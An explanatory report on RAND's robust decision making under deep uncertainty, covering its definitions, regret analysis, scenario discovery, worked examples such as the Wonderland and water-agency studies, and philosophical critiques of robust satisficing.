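# Deep uncertainty: RAND's robust decision making and its use in AI strategy

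## What deep uncertainty is and when a decision has it

A decision has deep uncertainty when the people making it do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are, or which outcomes would be better. The term comes from policy analysis, and analysts use it mostly for choices whose effects last for decades, such as choices about water supply, energy systems and coastal defences.

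The usual starting definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book on long-term policy from RAND, an American nonprofit research institute. A decision involves deep uncertainty when analysts do not know, or the people with a say in the decision disagree about, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the parts of a system affect one another, the probability distributions for the main variables in those models, or the value of the possible outcomes. The field that studies such decisions is called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), and RAND's method within it is robust decision making (RDM).

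A model here is any account of what leads to what. Engineers can repeatedly test a model of an aircraft wing against real wings, but nobody can test a model of the world economy of 2080 that way. Lempert and colleagues note that critics can always accuse a long-range model of omitting the factor that will turn out to matter. Two analysts who share a climate model may still disagree about the probability that some new technology will make emissions cheap to cut. People who agree on every forecast may still differ in their values, such as how much economic growth they would give up for a cleaner environment. For that reason, the RAND team's worked example on sustainable development used four different measures of a good outcome.

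Deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as ignorance. If one minister is sure that the sea will rise by half a metre and the finance ministry is equally sure of another figure, the government has no agreed number to plan with. Lempert and colleagues expect this in public disputes, where the evidence leaves enough room for each side to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. An analysis that needs everyone to accept its assumptions first can then end in gridlock before it compares any options.

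Experts can face deep uncertainty even when they agree, because agreement doesn't prove that they know what will happen. In the 1950s, RAND researchers devised the Delphi technique, which polls experts anonymously in rounds and shows them one another's answers until their views converge. In 1964, T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer used it to have a panel describe the world of 2000. Lempert and colleagues later checked the panel's eight projections and found that seven had failed; the experts had expected regional weather control and mining on the Moon.

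### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Deep uncertainty builds on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. The field's handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), summarises Knight's risk as the part of the unknown that people can calculate and so control, and his uncertainty as the rest. According to the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) in *Tough enough?*, the best-known later version is the one Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. In their scheme, a person decides under certainty when each action leads to one known outcome, under risk when each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, and under uncertainty when those probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

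Both distinctions concern only probabilities. The RAND definition also covers the model and the values. It includes cases in which the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, whereas someone who faces uncertainty in Luce and Raiffa's sense knows all the possible outcomes. Lempert and colleagues wrote the definition themselves but took the word "deep" from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on the position of climate policymakers.

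*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), published the same year as the RAND book, replaced the two-way split with a scale. The last column adds this report's own examples to the paper's definitions.

| Level | What people know | Example: the sea at the mouth of a river |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Everything, exactly | None; this is an unattainable ideal |
| Statistical uncertainty | Enough to describe the unknown adequately in statistical terms | Next year's highest tide, from a long gauge record |
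| Scenario uncertainty | A range of outcomes, but too little about the mechanisms to give each a probability | Sea level in 2100 along several paths of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Recognised ignorance | Neither the mechanisms nor the statistics, and only a weak basis for scenarios | How a large ice sheet breaks up in a climate nobody has observed |
| Total ignorance | Not even that they do not know | By its nature, nobody can give one |

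Mogensen and Thorstad match statistical uncertainty to what Luce and Raiffa call risk, and scenario uncertainty to what they call uncertainty, which leaves the two lower levels unmatched. Mogensen and Thorstad also suggest adding a level just below statistical uncertainty for imprecise probabilities, as when someone cannot put an event's probability at 20 per cent but can say that it lies between 10 and 40 per cent.

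Walker and colleagues also ask whether an uncertainty lies in the model's boundary, equations, inputs or parameters. A planner can have excellent data and sound equations but be answering the wrong question. Walker and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty that comes from imperfect knowledge, which research may reduce, from uncertainty that comes from inherent variability, which research may not reduce. Even when the cause is imperfect knowledge, more research can leave people less certain because it reveals complications that nobody suspected.

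The field has no generally accepted definition of deep uncertainty, as *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophical paper on these methods, notes in a footnote. The wording varies even within one author's work. A set of slides by Lempert mentions likelihoods and the link between actions and consequences but leaves out values. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* gives a broader definition that includes the boundaries of the system and the decisions people make over time as they interact with the system they are trying to steer.

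One of these differences affects which decisions count as deeply uncertain. Marchau and colleagues number their levels from 1 to 4 and reserve "deep" for Level 4, where there are many plausible futures or the future is unknown. A handful of plausible futures without probabilities is only Level 3, and their example is leaving an umbrella in the car in case of rain. Under RAND's definition, a Level 3 problem would already qualify, since nobody knows the probabilities. In an encyclopedia entry that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, uncertainty becomes deep when people can't even rank the futures from more to less likely. Because the boundary is unclear, it is more useful to ask which of the three parts is missing for a given decision, and how badly, than whether the decision counts as deeply uncertain.

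### Testing a decision

The 2003 definition turns into three questions that anyone can put to a decision:

1. Do the parties accept one account of how their actions lead to results, and has anybody checked it against cases like this one?
2. Is there a record of similar cases, long and stable enough for the parties to accept the probabilities it gives?
3. Do the parties rank the possible outcomes in the same order?

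A "no" to any of them points to deep uncertainty. But somebody disputes almost any assumption, so two further questions help keep the test from being applied too broadly. The first is whether evidence could settle the dispute before the decision is due. Lempert and colleagues allow that scientists might agree on a probability distribution for a physical quantity, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, firmly enough to convince any reasonable party. The second is whether the dispute affects the choice. They recommend checking how far the assumed probabilities would have to move before the conclusion changed. If one option comes out best on everyone's estimates, people can choose it without agreeing on the estimates.

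Pricing motor insurance counts as ordinary risk. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 similar drivers, and its records show that about 5 in 100 claim in a year, for £3,000 on average. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability, so the expected cost of claims per policy is 5 per cent of £3,000, or £150. The insurer adds its expenses and a margin to set the price. Other actuaries with the same records would reach a similar figure, and with so many policies, the total cost of claims each year stays close to its expected value. If repair costs jump, the insurer finds out within months and charges more at the next renewal. It would have much less evidence for deciding whether to build its business around private cars for the next forty years.

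The Thames Estuary 2100 project set out to strengthen the flood defences along the river through central London for the next hundred years, and *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* uses it as the standard illustration of a deeply uncertain problem. A wall that is too low leaves historic parts of the city open to flooding as the seas rise, while one that is too high wastes billions of pounds and holds back London's economy. The answer to the first question is no, because global climate models do not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. The answer to the second is also no, because no past century resembles the coming one, and the height of the sea depends partly on how much greenhouse gas people emit in future decades. The third is at least doubtful, since many of the Londoners who pay for a high wall will not be alive when the city needs it. A wall is also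 expensive to build twice, whereas the insurer can correct its price every year. The project's planners kept the traditional tools of decision theory and supplemented them with ideas from DMDU.

Planners can mistake the second kind of decision for the first. Most of the studies that forecast traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. Marchau and colleagues report that twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than forecast, with devastating consequences for the project. Passenger forecasting looks much like insurance pricing, and the forecasters had plenty of records to work from, but those records described a market that was about to change.

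Lempert and colleagues accept that expected-value analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold, and that it makes sense for many short-term problems, where analysts have solid grounds for limiting the alternatives and estimating the odds. Lempert (2015) likewise says in a talk that traditional risk management works well when uncertainty is limited. He warns that under deep uncertainty, analysts often underestimate what they do not know, competing analyses contribute to gridlock, and decision makers overlook possible surprises because the numbers look more solid than they are.

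Marchau and colleagues think a full DMDU analysis is likely to be worth the effort when the uncertainty is deep, the decision makers have many options, and the system is too complicated for experts to trace a policy's effects by intuition. If there are few options, standard analysis will work about as well, and if experts can trace the effects intuitively, a few written scenarios may be enough.

A critic could argue that deep uncertainty is just ordinary uncertainty with wide error bars, since a careful person can always put some probability on anything, if only as a measure of her own confidence. Marchau and colleagues report that some climate researchers think the science cannot support reliable probabilities for future climates, while others reply that if experts withhold their estimates, laypeople will substitute worse ones. That reply has force, and Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities,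 though they find them more useful late in an analysis, once it has narrowed the uncertainties to a few. They object to resting the whole decision on one set of probabilities, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and because one party's honest guess gives the other parties no reason to accept it. The critic's argument seems stronger for a person deciding alone than for a group.

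If people cannot rely on an average over futures, they need another goal. A robust strategy does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Satisficing, an idea from the social scientist Herbert Simon, means taking an option that is good enough by a standard the chooser set in advance. For example, a shopper who satisfices might buy the first apple that is ripe, unblemished and under three dollars a pound. RDM's proponents often combine robustness and satisficing, though philosophers dispute whether the combination is a sound rule for making choices.

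### How the field began

The methods grew out of an argument about computer models. In the early 1980s RAND worked hard on simulating combat to help the US government choose weapons and strategy, and everybody knew the simulations were imperfect. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force sailed south. While the ships were still at sea, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned whether a model could give useful insight if nobody could trust its predictions.

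In 1993 Steven Bankes, who later co-wrote the 2003 book, distinguished two ways of using models. Some models combine the known facts into a stand-in for the real system, and analysts can use them to predict. When too little is known for that, modellers have to guess at the details, and a run of the model shows how the world would behave if the guesses were right. Bankes called making many such runs with different guesses exploratory modelling. The runs can show which guesses a plan depends on, even if the model is useless for forecasting.

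Two planning traditions also contributed to the method. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners search an existing plan for assumptions that would make it fail if they proved false. Scenario planning got its name from Herman Kahn, also of RAND, who reportedly adopted the word "scenario" when the Hollywood studios switched to "screenplay". A group writes three or four contrasting stories about the future and tests its plans against each. Lempert and colleagues credit the technique with helping Shell respond quickly when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s, but they complain that any choice of three or four stories is arbitrary and that the technique offers no systematic way to compare policies. The decision analysts of the 1950s had reduced the future to a few best estimates partly because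 computers were weak. By 2003, computing was cheap enough for the RAND team to propose testing strategies against hundreds to millions of scenarios.

RAND set up its Pardee Center for long-range policy in 2001 with a gift from Frederick S. Pardee, and the 2003 book was one of the center's early publications. Researchers elsewhere, many of them in the Netherlands, worked on related methods. The field gained a professional body, the Society for Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty, in December 2015, and the 2019 handbook came out with the society's backing.

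The tradition's stated purpose has shifted since the book. In 2003 the concern was that people ignored the long term because nobody could analyse it credibly. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, is more concerned with trust. The Great Acceleration is the past seventy-five years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. He thinks this makes some transformation of society inevitable. Experts have to give advice during that transformation knowing that events will surprise them, and he argues that giving advice as predictions can then undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He wants analysts to use several models instead of one, treat learning as part of the work, and develop robust solutions with stakeholders. He believes this can repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, decision makers and the public.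 That is a large claim for a method of analysis, and in 2019 its practitioners still listed a fuller evaluation of RDM's impact as future work.

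## How to carry out a robust decision making analysis

Robust decision making begins with a plan and searches for the futures in which it would fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis "backward", because an ordinary policy analysis begins with a forecast and ends with a recommended plan. In one of their examples, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 that relied on pumping 75 per cent more groundwater and recycling seven times as much water as before. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

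### Framing the problem and building the ensemble

Analysts first sort what everyone knows, wants and fears under four letters, XLRM:

- X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the things that matter but lie outside the decision makers' control. The water agency's included the future climate and the price of imported water.
- L stands for levers, the actions available. A strategy is a combination of levers, such as more recycling plus more storage.
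- R stands for relationships, the account of how levers and uncertainties produce results. It is usually a computer model.
- M stands for measures, the standards by which the parties judge the results. The agency looked at the cost of supplying water and the cost of running short.

Each complete choice of X and R defines a future. Deciding what to leave out is hard, and the decision depends a good deal on who takes part. Analysts know they have framed the problem badly when somebody names a policy or a danger that the model cannot represent. Lempert and colleagues at RAND faced this problem while preparing their 2003 study of sustainable development. They considered International Futures, a respected model covering 162 countries, but its equations assumed that markets would work properly all century. They rejected it because it could not produce a collapse of institutions, so they could not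 use it to test whether any policy would prevent one. They chose a far cruder model that they could alter.

The analysts then set a plausible range for each uncertainty. Six uncertainties with ten values each give a million combinations, so the analysts draw a sample of futures from the ranges. A common technique, Latin hypercube sampling, spreads a limited number of points evenly over all the ranges at once. For the water agency, 200 futures were enough.

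Lempert and colleagues would rather make the ranges too wide than too narrow, because people can examine and remove an implausible future if it affects the results, but a future that nobody generated can't reveal a strategy's weakness. Known facts still limit the ranges, and the team required its own model to reproduce past trends. If every candidate strategy succeeds in every future, the ensemble is probably too narrow, since it should include any plausible future in which at least one strategy fails.

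### Running the strategies and computing regret

The computer now runs every strategy in every future and scores each run on each measure. One of the smaller grids in the 2003 study had 16 strategies and 121 futures, for a total of 1,936 runs.

Analysts can judge those scores as they stand or convert them to regret. Raw scores suit a fixed standard, such as a legal limit on pollution. Regret is more useful when futures differ so much that the raw scores mostly reflect how kind the future was. For strategy j in future f, the formula is:

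Regret(j, f) = max[Performance(j′, f)] − Performance(j, f)

The maximum runs over all the candidate strategies j′, and analysts repeat the calculation for each measure of value. A regret of zero means no other candidate would have done better in that future. Some analysts divide the regret by the best strategy's performance, because falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000.

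Here is an invented example with three strategies and four futures. Each cell gives the payoff, with the regret in brackets. The expected values assume probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A strategy passes in a future if its regret there is at most 25.

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Expected value | Futures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 90 (0) | 60 (5) | 0 (70) | 85 | 3 |
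| B | 80 (20) | 70 (20) | 60 (5) | 50 (20) | 74 | 4 |
| C | 40 (60) | 45 (45) | 65 (0) | 70 (0) | 46 | 2 |

Strategy A has the highest expected value, and strategy B passes in the most futures. B is not the best strategy in any future, but it is always close to the best.

This result depends heavily on the regret limit of 25. If the client would tolerate a regret of only 15, B would pass in one future and A would still pass in three. When a small change in the limit reverses the ranking like this, the client needs a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on which strategy it favours. Low regret can also hide a disastrous outcome. If every strategy on the list ends in ruin, the least ruinous one has a regret of zero, so someone has to check the raw payoffs as well.

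### Scenario discovery

A's failure in Future 4 is easy to see in the table, but nobody can spot such failures by eye across thousands of futures and dozens of uncertainties. Analysts therefore use scenario discovery, a statistical search for the few conditions under which a strategy fails. They start by marking each run as a success or a failure. The water agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the plan's best estimate, and its plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

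The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It treats each run as a point in a space with one axis for every uncertainty. PRIM starts with a box around all the points and tries cutting a thin slice off each side in turn, with the thickness set by the analyst. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit for transport planners, the algorithm keeps the cut that most increases the concentration of the runs of interest, then repeats the process on the remaining box until it meets a stopping rule. The sides of the final box give a set of conditions that can be stated plainly, such as "rainfall falls by at least this much and imports cost at least that much".

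Density and coverage measure how good a box is. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures, and coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, adds interpretability, which means having few enough boxes and conditions for people to understand the result. These aims conflict. In a worked example from *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, EMA Workbench's guide to its open-source package, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100 per cent. But its coverage is only 51 per cent, and describing it requires restrictions on six inputs.

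The analyst therefore has to choose how much density to give up for a larger or simpler box. A low-density box includes many cases that aren't failures, and a low-coverage box misses most of the failures. If the box moves when the analyst repeats the search on a new sample, it probably describes the sample more than the model. According to *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, a set of university course notes for CEVE 421/521, other classifiers can do the same job, though logistic regression assumes a linear boundary between success and failure.

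For the water agency, failures occurred only when three of the six uncertain parameters were unfavourable together: precipitation fell by 10 per cent or more, the share of it seeping into the region's aquifers dropped by 3 per cent or more, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. The managers could now discuss this specific danger instead of "climate uncertainty" in general.

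### Redesigning the strategy and presenting the trade-offs

Once people know how a strategy fails, they can try to repair it, often by making it adaptive. RAND's analysts tested a version of the water plan in which the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. The near-term actions stayed the same, but failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water, which reduced failures to 25. Adding every near-term improvement to the original plan would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

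Analysts have to run a repaired strategy through the whole search again, because it may have new weaknesses. If they retest it only in the futures that prompted the repair, they will find that it works. Marchau and colleagues describe a more thorough test in an early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. The study's conclusion rested on six of the model's thirty uncertain inputs. While the researchers wrote their paper, they left an algorithm searching the other inputs for a plausible counterexample, and it found none.

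At some point time, money or ideas run out, and the analysts have to present what remains. Suppose nobody can improve on the three strategies in the invented example. Compared with A, B gives up 20 in Futures 1 and 2, ties in Future 3 and gains 50 in Future 4. Keep the probability of Future 3 at 0.1 and call the probability of Future 4 p. Futures 1 and 2 then share the remaining 0.9 − p, and it makes no difference how they share it. B has the higher expected value when 50p is greater than 20 × (0.9 − p), which means when p is above about 26 per cent. So the analysts can ask their client a single question: is Future 4 more likely than that? She may not know, but she can see what she would be betting on. (Philosophers dispute whether B's four passes are a reason to choose it, or whether counting futures just hides an assumption about their probabilities.)

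In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues report in the 2013 brief that, of 17 uncertain parameters, two mattered most to whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would cover none of these losses, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of compensation, it would save them money. A summary that named the best policy without giving the conditions under which it fails would have hidden the importance of that assumption.

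### The 2003 study of sustainable development

Lempert and colleagues gave the fullest early demonstration in their 2003 book, where they studied what people should do now to keep economic growth from wrecking the environment over the coming century. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South and follows their economies, populations and environments. In the model, pollution does lasting damage once it passes a threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is until they have crossed it. The model had 43 uncertain inputs, including the costs of cutting pollution and how well future leaders would respond to trouble.

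The four measures scored each future by its average yearly rate of improvement. The narrowest counted only income and lifespan in the North, and the broadest covered the whole world and included the environment. On a world measure of income and lifespan, the twentieth century scores 2.1 per cent. The team compared one percentage point of regret to the difference between living through that century and living through a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

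In the first round, policy could only speed up "decoupling", the rate at which pollution per unit of economic output falls. The team tried 16 fixed strategies, which added 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points to this rate in each of two regions. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, added one point in both. It did very well on the narrowest measure, and it had little or no regret on all four measures in re-creations of three well-known scenarios by the Global Scenario Group, a team of sustainability researchers. Planners who relied on those three scenarios would have had good reason to adopt it. But on the broadest measure it failed badly wherever economic growth outpaced decoupling. A much stronger strategy, Crash Effort, coped with those futures but wasted money in futures where little intervention was needed. For each of the 16 strategies, a computer search found futures in which it failed badly on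 at least one measure, because a fixed strategy commits to one level of effort before anyone knows how much the century will need.

The team therefore let strategies adapt. No Increase set a milestone for both regions. From 2010, policy had to make pollution per unit of output fall as fast as the economy grew. This strategy looked robust at first, so the team searched from 500 random starting points for futures in which it would fail. In the worst one, the environment could absorb nearly ten times the current pollution, the South's economy could grow at 7.5 per cent a year, and cutting pollution there cost about ten times what it had in the past. The milestone needlessly destroyed the South's economy. No Increase scored −7 per cent on the broadest measure, while a strategy with no milestone in the South scored 6 per cent, a regret of 13 points for No Increase.

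That future is extreme, but it reflects a familiar fear that strict environmental rules will keep poor countries poor. The next strategy, Safety Valve, addressed this fear by keeping the milestone but relaxing it whenever the yearly cost rose above 1 per cent of a region's GDP. It did about as well as No Increase in most of the futures the team mapped, and much better where growth was fast and decoupling was slow.

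Safety Valve did badly if cutting pollution was expensive and people's health was very sensitive to pollution, because its cost limit let pollution rise until epidemics swept the South. It scored −10 per cent in its worst future, although even the best alternative scored only −2 per cent there. No Increase had depended mostly on economic conditions, whereas Safety Valve depended more on the environment's resilience and on the values and competence of future leaders, which today's governments may find harder to influence.

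To assess the remaining risk, the team sampled 2,278 futures and found that Safety Valve had a regret above 2 points in 51 of them. The best alternative in those 51 was a looser pair of milestones that governments would enforce whatever the cost. For that alternative to be the better choice overall, each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any of the other futures. Together they would then have a probability of a little under a fifth, compared with about 2 per cent if all the futures were equally likely. When the team allowed for an unexpected leap in technology, the factor of nearly ten fell to about five. Science could not establish those odds, and the team left the judgement to decision makers.

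Lempert and colleagues did not offer the Safety Valve strategy as advice to governments. The Wonderland model left out most real policies, including education, and a panel of RAND experts stood in for the stakeholders. The analysis is still a persuasive demonstration, because each new strategy responded to a specific failure of the one before.

### Evidence that the method helps its users

Most accounts of RDM's success come from the people who developed it. RAND reports that its analysis helped the water agency win support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change, and that its insurance study contributed to the debate before Congress renewed the guarantee. Both claims may well be true, but neither case shows what would have happened without RAND's work.

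Two studies tested parts of the method more directly, though Lempert co-wrote both. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used behavioural experiments and structured interviews with decision makers to evaluate the scenarios that scenario discovery produces. Marchau and colleagues cite it to support their view that scenarios tied to a stress test can avoid the bias and arbitrariness of hand-picked ones. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared the effects of scenarios and forecasts on participants who were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. The handbook cites this experiment for the claim that people consider a wider range of futures when analysts present them as possibilities without ranking them by probability.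 Both studies are useful tests of how to present futures to people, but they can't show whether organisations that use the whole method make decisions that turn out better years later.

Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Marchau and colleagues say that the expense of building a suitable model often makes RDM unaffordable. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help with participatory modelling, in which analysts turn stakeholders' descriptions of a problem into a working model. They used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, a fast model that OpenAI has since replaced. It had to identify the parts of the problem, describe the problem from two parties' points of view, combine the two descriptions into one model and write that model in Python. The researchers ran each of three cases four times: a standard exercise about a polluted lake, an electricity market problem described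 in full, and the same electricity market problem described briefly.

When the description was complete, the language model needed on average about four corrections per run for the lake and three for the market. With the brief description it needed about six, mostly to supply missing information. Its code was less dependable. In one lake run it treated a deeply uncertain parameter as a constant, got a probability distribution wrong and miscalculated the pollution threshold. Pei and colleagues caught such errors with tests, and warn that code can run without crashing and still give wrong results.

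No real stakeholders took part, and the researchers could check the output against an existing, complete description of each problem. The lake problem also has a public reference program. A town council and its analysts would have no such description to check against, and a misplaced threshold could change which strategies appear to fail.

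## How to choose a strategy, and Mogensen and Thorstad's objections

After a robust decision making analysis, decision makers have a few strategies and an account of where each one fails, but they still have to choose. In the invented example, strategy A had the highest expected value, 85 against 74 for B, but B was never far from the best in the four futures. RDM's developers would lean towards B, while someone who maximises expected value would choose A and ask why B's consistency is worth giving up 11 points on average.

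### The trouble with a single best guess

Suppose that only Futures 1 and 4 can happen. A is worth 100 in Future 1 and 0 in Future 4, B is worth 80 and 50, and C is worth 40 and 70. The client's best guess is that Future 4 has a probability of 20 per cent, but her evidence is consistent with anything from 10 to 50 per cent. At 20 per cent, A has an expected value of 80, B 74 and C 46. At 50 per cent, A's expected value drops to 50 and B's only to 65.

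The philosopher John Broome's advice would lead her to choose A. His *Climate Matters* (2012) addresses climate policy, where the evidence does not settle every probability that matters. Mogensen and Thorstad quote his advice to keep to expected value theory, because it is well founded, and to "do your best with probabilities and values".

The case for robustness is that A's lead depends on a number the client has little reason to trust. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry behind RDM is that the best policy under one guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities the evidence allows. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also avoids single guesses. Its reports use five levels of confidence and a ten-point scale of likelihood, with each term on the scale covering a range of probabilities.

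Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice wherever people cannot meaningfully specify probabilities. The chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. Schwartz and his colleagues suggest that people who try to maximise utility without meaningful probabilities may be deceiving themselves.

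Working at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examined RDM's version of this rule in a paper they circulated in November 2020 and published in the journal *Synthese* in 2022. They think their objections may have answers, though these would change how RDM's developers usually present the rule. They reach no firm verdict and mainly conclude that the rule deserves further clarification and assessment.

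Philosophers already had several rules for making decisions when the evidence allows a range of probabilities. They often picture the range as a committee whose members each hold one exact probability. The table applies five of these rules to the client's choice, with one committee member for each probability from 10 to 50 per cent.

| Rule | Which strategies it permits | Result here |
|---|---|---|
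| Liberal | Any with the highest expected value for at least one member | A or B |
| Maximal | Any that no single rival beats for every member | A or B |
| Conservative | Only one with the highest expected value for every member | None |
| MaxMinEU | The one whose lowest expected value is highest | B, with 65 against A's 50 |
| HurwiczEU | The one with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | B at equal weights; A if the highest counts for more than about 54 per cent |

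Mogensen and Thorstad find all five rules unsatisfactory. Under Liberal and Maximal, one member can make a plan permissible even when the rest prefer something else, and under Conservative one member can block every plan. The last two rules depend only on each strategy's extremes, so the moderate members have no effect. The number of members who support a plan seems to be what matters, and robust satisficing takes it into account, but that number is hard to define without probabilities.

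### Whether counting futures assumes probabilities

In the full example, B passes in all four futures, A in three and C in two. Now suppose an analyst splits Future 4 into three variants that differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the payoffs. B then passes in all six futures, C in four and A in three. C has overtaken A, although nothing about the world has changed. If every future counts equally, the split has raised the weight of the old Future 4 from a quarter to a half.

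Large ensembles have the same problem, though it is harder to see. If an analyst samples a cost evenly between 1 and 100, about nine-tenths of the futures have a cost above 10. If the analyst samples it evenly on a logarithmic scale, half do. The same strategy could have quite different pass rates under the two methods, and neither rate is the probability that the strategy will succeed.

The rule's history strengthens the suspicion. Lempert has presented robust satisficing as inspired by the domain criterion, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s for people who have no idea which future is likely. Someone using Starr's criterion considers every possible assignment of probabilities, weights them equally, and picks the strategy that has the highest expected value on the most assignments. With only Futures 1 and 4, A is best when the probability of Future 4 is below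 about 29 per cent, B is best from there to about 67 per cent, and C is best above that. The criterion therefore selects B, which is best over 38 per cent of the range, compared with 33 per cent for C and 29 per cent for A.

Starr preferred this to the older Laplace criterion, which assigns every future the same probability and maximises expected value, because he thought the Laplace criterion depended too much on one set of probabilities. But his equal weights are themselves second-order probabilities, that is, probabilities about which set of probabilities is right.

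In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta described another ancestor of robust decision making, which scores the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes it leaves open. If ten outcomes are acceptable and a first step keeps six of them open, it scores 0.6. They pointed out that a planner would make the same choice using the Laplace criterion, with each acceptable outcome valued at 1 and every other outcome at 0.

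The statistician Leonard Savage had already explained why second-order probabilities don't help someone who lacks first-order ones. Suppose a person thinks that exactly one probability is right on her evidence, is unsure which, and sets her own confidence by her best estimate of it. Then for any hypothesis H:

Pr(H) = E[Ev(H)]

Ev(H) is the probability that the evidence supports, and E averages the candidate probabilities, weighted by her confidence in each. If she gives equal weight to every probability of Future 4 from 0 to 100 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, so a rule designed for people without probabilities gives her an exact one. She could then calculate expected values of 50 for A, 65 for B and 55 for C.

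Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that RDM's defenders could reply by drawing on philosophers such as James Joyce, who hold that when evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person should have an imprecise opinion. The whole range from 10 to 50 per cent describes that opinion, and no single number in it is the correct one. A probability measure needs a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If no member of the committee has the right answer, the share of members who support B is not a probability, just as a candidate with 60 per cent of the vote does not have a 60 per cent chance of being right.

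Mogensen and Thorstad are "not wholly persuaded" by this reply, as Mogensen put it in a talk. People may find the count appealing only because they implicitly treat it as a probability. DMDU researchers also tend to describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. Most RDM studies count futures, not probability distributions. Exactly one future will happen, so a list of futures is the kind of list to which probabilities can be assigned, and Mogensen and Thorstad think it is harder in that case to rebut the objection that counting implicitly assumes probabilities.

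The objection is sound, but it affects some results more than others. B passes in every future, so reweighting the futures can't lower its score. The comparison between A and C is worthless without a reason for the weights. When no strategy passes in every future, analysts do better to calculate how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice, as they did with the 26 per cent threshold between A and B. The 2003 study did something similar for Safety Valve, though its odds still depended on how the team sampled futures.

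### Why accept "good enough"?

Robustness alone does not require satisficing. Starr's chooser also wants robustness, but he counts the cases in which a strategy is best. If the client does the same in the four-future example, A and C are each best in two futures and B in none, so B appeals to her only if she also counts futures in which a strategy is nearly best.

Herbert Simon's reason for accepting a good enough option does not apply here, though RDM's developers sometimes cite him. Simon's shopper takes the first good apple because looking at more apples takes time, whereas the client already has all the strategies and their results in front of her. Her position is closer to that of a house seller discussed by the philosopher Michael Slote in the 1980s. Slote argued that the seller may reasonably take a good enough price even if she could get a higher one with no extra effort, a claim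 many people find hard to accept. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM's users need not go so far, because they can treat robust satisfaction as a condition that any choice must meet and then use other grounds to choose among the strategies that meet it, for instance by discarding any that another strategy beats outright.

Their own case for satisficing comes from voting theory. In plurality voting each voter names one favourite, and in approval voting each voter names every candidate she finds acceptable. Let R be the set of probability functions that the evidence allows, and let μ measure the size of any part of R. The two rules then score an option o as follows:

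- Domain criterion (plurality voting): V(o) = μ(Mₒ), where Mₒ is the part of R on which o has the highest expected value.
- Robust satisficing (approval voting): V(o) = μ(Sₒ), where Sₒ is the part of R on which o's expected value is satisfactory.

Under either rule, the chooser takes the option with the highest score.

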